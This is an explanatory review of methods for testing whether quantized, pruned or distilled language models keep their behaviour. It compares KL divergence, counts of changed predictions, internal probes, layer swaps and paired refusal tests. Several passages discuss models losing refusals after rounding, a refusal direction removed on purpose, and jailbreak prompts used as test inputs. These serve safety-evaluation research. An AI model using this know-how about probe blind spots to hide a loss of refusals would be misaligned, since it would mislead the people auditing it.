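Software can still miscalculate KL divergence. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard KL function in PyTorch, a programming library, on quantized copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The function was least accurate for the copies closest to the original. On two 8-bit copies, it understated the average divergence by 19.0% and 4.4%, and it returned negative values, which are impossible for a true KL divergence, for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. With one setting, it returned a divergence of exactly zero. Computing the divergence directly from the models' scores avoids nearly all of this error.

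A very low KL divergence is good evidence that a model has kept its abilities. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added noise of different strengths to six models and tested their reasoning, knowledge, math, programming and retrieval. All six kept their original accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the divergence grew. None of the tests measured refusals, so they don't show whether the same threshold preserves them. Many useful 4-bit copies also exceed the threshold, including those that Tseng and colleagues made with YAQA.

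KL divergence from the original model separates badly damaged copies from good ones but doesn't rank the good ones. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all the copies, higher divergence went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. Perplexity did no better within this group.

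Nikolić and colleagues partly guaranteed this result by drawing the group's boundary where the correlation stopped being significant. Their test on single prompts is more convincing. For each programming problem that only one of two copies solved, they picked the copy with the lower divergence. Across five pairs of copies, this picked the one with the right answer 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

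They explain the failure with a formula for the change in a benchmark score:

change in score = V(2f − 1) / N.

Here N is the number of questions, V is the number that only one of the two models answers correctly, and f is the share of those V questions that the altered model gets right. If N is 500 and V is 40, the score stays the same when f is one half and falls by 4 percentage points when f is one quarter. KL divergence tracked V but gave little information about f. A KL check on harmful requests could have the same weakness, showing that many replies had changed but not whether the model refused more or less often.

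### Changed predictions and changed answers

An engineer who has run both models on the same text can also count the positions where the most likely next token changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares this count with KL divergence in 802 altered copies of 19 models. For small errors, the count grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. This is because the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to the error, while KL divergence changes with the square of the error. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only about halves the number of changed predictions.

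The relation between average divergence and changed predictions also depends on how the divergence is spread over the text. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have an average divergence of 0.01. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.01. In the second, one token has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none. If the chance of a changed prediction is proportional to the square root of each token's divergence, the first text has ten times as many expected changes as the second.

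The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-32B that Chen and colleagues tested shows how the measures can disagree:

| Text | Rise in cross-entropy | KL divergence | Top predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.7% | 0.045 | 10.7% |
| Wikipedia | 1.5% | 0.090 | 12.7% |
| Math | 3.3% | 0.079 | 8.3% |

Math text had the largest rise in cross-entropy but the fewest changed predictions. Felicio found that in math solutions a few tokens account for most of the divergence, because the model predicts the others with near certainty.

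Felicio recommends total variation for comparing results across reports. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the text, and it came close to the share of changed predictions without adjustment. When two copies came from different models and texts, KL divergence was lower for the copy with more changed predictions in 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for total variation. Within one model and one text, KL divergence almost never ranked two copies wrongly.

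Even an exact count of changed predictions doesn't measure how much harm they do. Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B in two ways that gave the same KL divergence on math problems and nearly the same number of changed predictions. One pruned model lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8. In an extreme case, a single changed token can make the model comply with a request it would have refused.

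Dutta and colleagues instead count the benchmark answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most 2%, but in some quantized models as many as 13.6% of the answers changed. The gains and losses nearly balanced because quantization changed a larger share of the wrong answers, where the top two options were closer in probability. In Llama 2 70B Chat, the average gap between those options was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

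Copies with many changed answers also wrote worse replies in a conversation test, so counting changed answers catches some damage that accuracy misses. However, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers also change when nobody has altered the model. Computers round each sum slightly, so the order of addition affects the result, and that order can depend on the hardware or on how many requests the computer handles at once. A count of changed answers therefore needs a baseline.

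### Internal probes

Probing a model's internal state before it writes a reply is much faster than generating and labeling replies, but probes have been poor at predicting which quantized models will refuse less.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar tested four probes on the AWQ and GPTQ builds and their originals. One measured the cosine similarity between each build's refusal direction and the original's. It stayed above 0.97 even in the build whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points, and it did not separate the dangerous builds from the others. Neither did changes in the model's confidence or in its uncertainty about the first token.

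The fourth probe measured rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much error as the rest, but this was generally true across the builds, so the probe did not identify the dangerous builds.

A high cosine shows that the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts still points the same way, but not how far each request moves the model along that direction. Kaya measured this distance, the projection onto the refusal direction, just before each model wrote or continued its reply. In the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, which complied more often after a forced start, the projection fell by 0.80. But it also fell by 0.61 in the MXFP4 build and by 0.66 in a build with random noise, and neither complied more often. On jailbreak prompts, the default build's projection fell further, by 1.42, with no significant change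 in compliance.

In Llama-3.2-3B, builds with a higher projection tended to comply less often. The exception was the build with twice the real rounding error, whose compliance fell the most even though its projection moved in the direction that should mean more compliance. An engineer who relied on the projection would get false alarms for some builds and wrong predictions for others.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader probe called JADR. It uses an averaged Jacobian to estimate which words each layer's activations favor most strongly at the end of a prompt. It takes the top 100 words at every layer and counts those on a list of 170 words connected with refusal, risk and illegality. The score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random harmful request has a higher count than a random harmless request that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 means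 the probe separates the two kinds of request no better than chance.

JADR detected the deliberate removal of refusals. It fell from 0.97 for Qwen3-4B to 0.59 for a version without its refusal direction, while the share of harmful replies rose from 4.8% to 90.4%. But a model can recognize danger without refusing. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training scored 0.98, although an automated grader marked 34.5% of its replies as harmful. Some of those marks may be wrong, because this version often declines a request and then offers a safer alternative, which the grader can mistake for compliance.

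The results on rounding are less informative because none of the six models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, so the experiment could not show whether JADR would detect a loss of refusals caused by rounding. SafetyAUC barely changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it fell most for Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.895 to 0.854, but that model's share of harmful replies also fell slightly. Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing the test is "not a safety certification" and recommend behavioral testing afterward.

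### Swapping layers between the two models

An SAE trained only on a model's output can match that output through a different computation. Swapping layers between the original and altered networks can reveal the difference. Suppose the original network has two layers that each multiply their input by 1, and the altered network's layers multiply by 2 and then by ½, so both networks give the same output. Running the original's first layer followed by the altered network's second gives half the correct output.

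Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used a training target based on this idea, the bridging loss, which Gao and colleagues had proposed in 2025 to link ordinary networks with networks whose weights are mostly zero. Hu and colleagues wanted to describe how training had changed a math model into a reasoning model. They put the math model's MLP layers into the reasoning model and added a small, sparse network to each one to make up the difference. If h(ℓ) is the reasoning model's state after block ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the imitation's, the loss adds up two divergences over all blocks:

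- the KL divergence from the reasoning model's normal output when its later blocks run on h′(ℓ)
- the KL divergence from the same output when the imitation's later blocks run on h(ℓ).

Computing every term would require many partial runs of both models, so Hu and colleagues tested one random crossing point at each training step. They also trained an imitation without the bridging loss. Checking only its hidden error would have missed the problem, because that error stayed very low while its KL divergence rose substantially when they swapped layers, most of all when they replaced the last layers of the reasoning model. In the imitation trained with the loss, swapping some layers never did more harm than replacing all of them, which suggests that later layers were not covering up earlier errors.

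This check matters most in interpretability. In a compressed model, a failed swap isn't necessarily a fault, since methods such as GPTAQ adjust later layers to correct earlier errors. A swap also requires hidden states of the same size, which rules out many teacher-student pairs. Hu and colleagues did not test refusals. Testing them with this or any other KL measurement would require text that includes harmful requests.

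### The wording of refusals

Kadadekar's most successful screen looks at how a model words its replies. The refusal-template index uses four features: the share of replies with the most common opening, the share of openings that occur only once, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of refusals. It measures how much each feature differs from the original model's, rescales the change to lie between 0 and 1, and adds the results:

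index = Σ wᵢ × (rescaled change in feature i).

Each weight wᵢ is proportional to the feature's correlation with the loss of refusals. Dangerous builds tended to lose their stock openings and write longer, more varied refusals.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 altered builds for direct safety testing. These included all ten dangerous builds: the nine that kept their quality scores while refusing less, and a 2-bit build of Mistral 7B that narrowly missed the quality limit. The other 12 were false alarms by that definition of dangerous.

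This is a weak test of the index, because Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff using the same 45 builds. The index still caught all ten dangerous builds when the weights were recalculated with each build left out in turn, but the features and the cutoff stayed the same. Even a perfect result on ten builds is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of 72%. The change in the share of unique openings caught nine of the ten by itself. The raw change in the refusal rate caught eight, which is puzzling because the definition of a dangerous build includes a drop of at least 10 points in that rate.

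The index also saves little work, because computing it requires the model's replies to harmful requests. Once an engineer has those replies, a judge can label the refusals directly.

### Paired tests with an 8-bit control

Kaya's paired tests also included an 8-bit build as a control, to measure how often a judge's labels change when a model has barely changed.

Running the same weights twice gave identical text every time. The 8-bit builds assigned almost the same likelihood to ordinary replies as the originals did, but when the start of the reply was forced, only 7% to 35% of their own replies matched the originals' word for word. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The overall rate of harmful replies shifted by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none of them significant.

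Many of these replies were close decisions that a tiny error can change in either direction. A single request that the original refuses and a quantized copy answers is therefore little evidence that quantization has made the model less safe overall, though it may still be a real failure for the person who receives the answer.

A large number of changed labels doesn't prove that a compressed model is more harmful. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B changed 104 of 562 labels after a forced start, but the rate of harmful replies stayed the same. When Kaya let the original model choose its words with some randomness, as deployed chatbots usually do, two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% between the original and the 4-bit build.

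The 8-bit control also helps detect faults in the test itself. If the 8-bit build had shown the same shift as the 4-bit build, the software or the judge might have caused it. On the jailbreak prompts, Llama's compliance fell by 10.3 points at 4 bits but by a nonsignificant 1.3 points at 8 bits.

A paired test can only detect changes in the behavior that its prompts bring out. Kaya's forced-start and jailbreak tests each detected a shift that the other missed. A refusal test missed the attitude to harm that Tang and Yen's students picked up from their teachers. The measured rate of harm also depends on the labels. Kaya's judge found harm in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies after a forced start, while Kaya's own labels implied 38.3%.

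Still, a single developer can run the most compute-intensive check. Kaya's whole study, with three models and dozens of builds, took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory.

### How many prompts a test needs

Kaya uses McNemar's test, as do Kübler and colleagues. The test ignores the prompts on which the two models have the same label. If the alteration has no overall effect, each changed label is equally likely to go either way.

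Only the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 54 of 400 jailbreak prompts, and only its 4-bit build complied with 13 others. If each of these 67 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in two million trials.

With 50 prompts, the same effect would give about 7 changes one way and 2 the other. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

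p = 2 × (36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.18.

The three numbers in parentheses are the numbers of ways to get 7, 8 and 9 heads in nine tosses. An engineer with these 50 results could not rule out chance, although the model's compliance had fallen by ten points.

Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detecting a real change. For a test that looks for shifts in both directions, it is approximately

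chance of detection ≈ Φ(δ√(N/c) − 1.96),

where N is the number of prompts, δ is the true shift in the rate, c is the share of labels that change, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 17% of labels change, as in the Llama example, an 80% chance of detection takes about 130 prompts for a shift of 10 points, 530 for 5 points and 3,300 for 2 points. Many audits use only 100 prompts per model, so they can easily miss a shift of 5 points.

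Comparing the original and altered models' answers question by question narrows the margin of error. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when a model is right about half the time and 10% of its answers change, treating the two sets of results as independent makes the margin about 2.2 times too wide. With paired results, they detected accuracy losses as small as 0.3%.

Leaving out prompts whose labels are unlikely to change saves more work. Kübler and colleagues removed almost half the questions from one benchmark and kept most of those whose answers changed. For refusals, this means favoring borderline requests over ones that every version of the model firmly refuses. The measured shift then applies to borderline requests and will probably be larger than the shift in everyday use.

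A nonsignificant result from a small test does not show that two models behave the same. Kaya called two builds equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Llama's result after a forced start met this standard with the judge's labels, where the interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0. With the smaller set of human labels, it ran from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to support any conclusion.

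### Failures and checks compared

The table pairs each check with four kinds of failure. "Measured" means researchers ran the check, or something very close to it, on that failure. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the check works or from related experiments. The checks in the second, third and fifth rows use ordinary text without harmful requests.

| Check | SAE error | Disabling edit | Refusal shift after rounding | Trait passed on by distillation |
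|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Catches (measured) | Catches (measured) | Can miss (measured) | Can miss (inferred) |
| KL divergence | Catches (measured) | Catches (inferred) | Can miss (inferred) | Can miss (inferred) |
| Changed predictions or answers | Catches (inferred) | Catches (inferred) | Can miss (inferred) | Can miss (inferred) |
| Internal probes | May catch a lost refusal direction (inferred) | Unknown | Unreliable (measured) | May catch a trait that is already known (inferred) |
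| Layer swaps | Catches, since a splice is itself a swap (measured) | Catches (inferred) | Can miss (inferred) | Can miss, and needs matching layer sizes (inferred) |
| Paired behavioral test | Catches if refusals change (inferred) | Catches (inferred) | Catches with enough suitable prompts (measured) | Catches if the prompts test for the trait (measured) |
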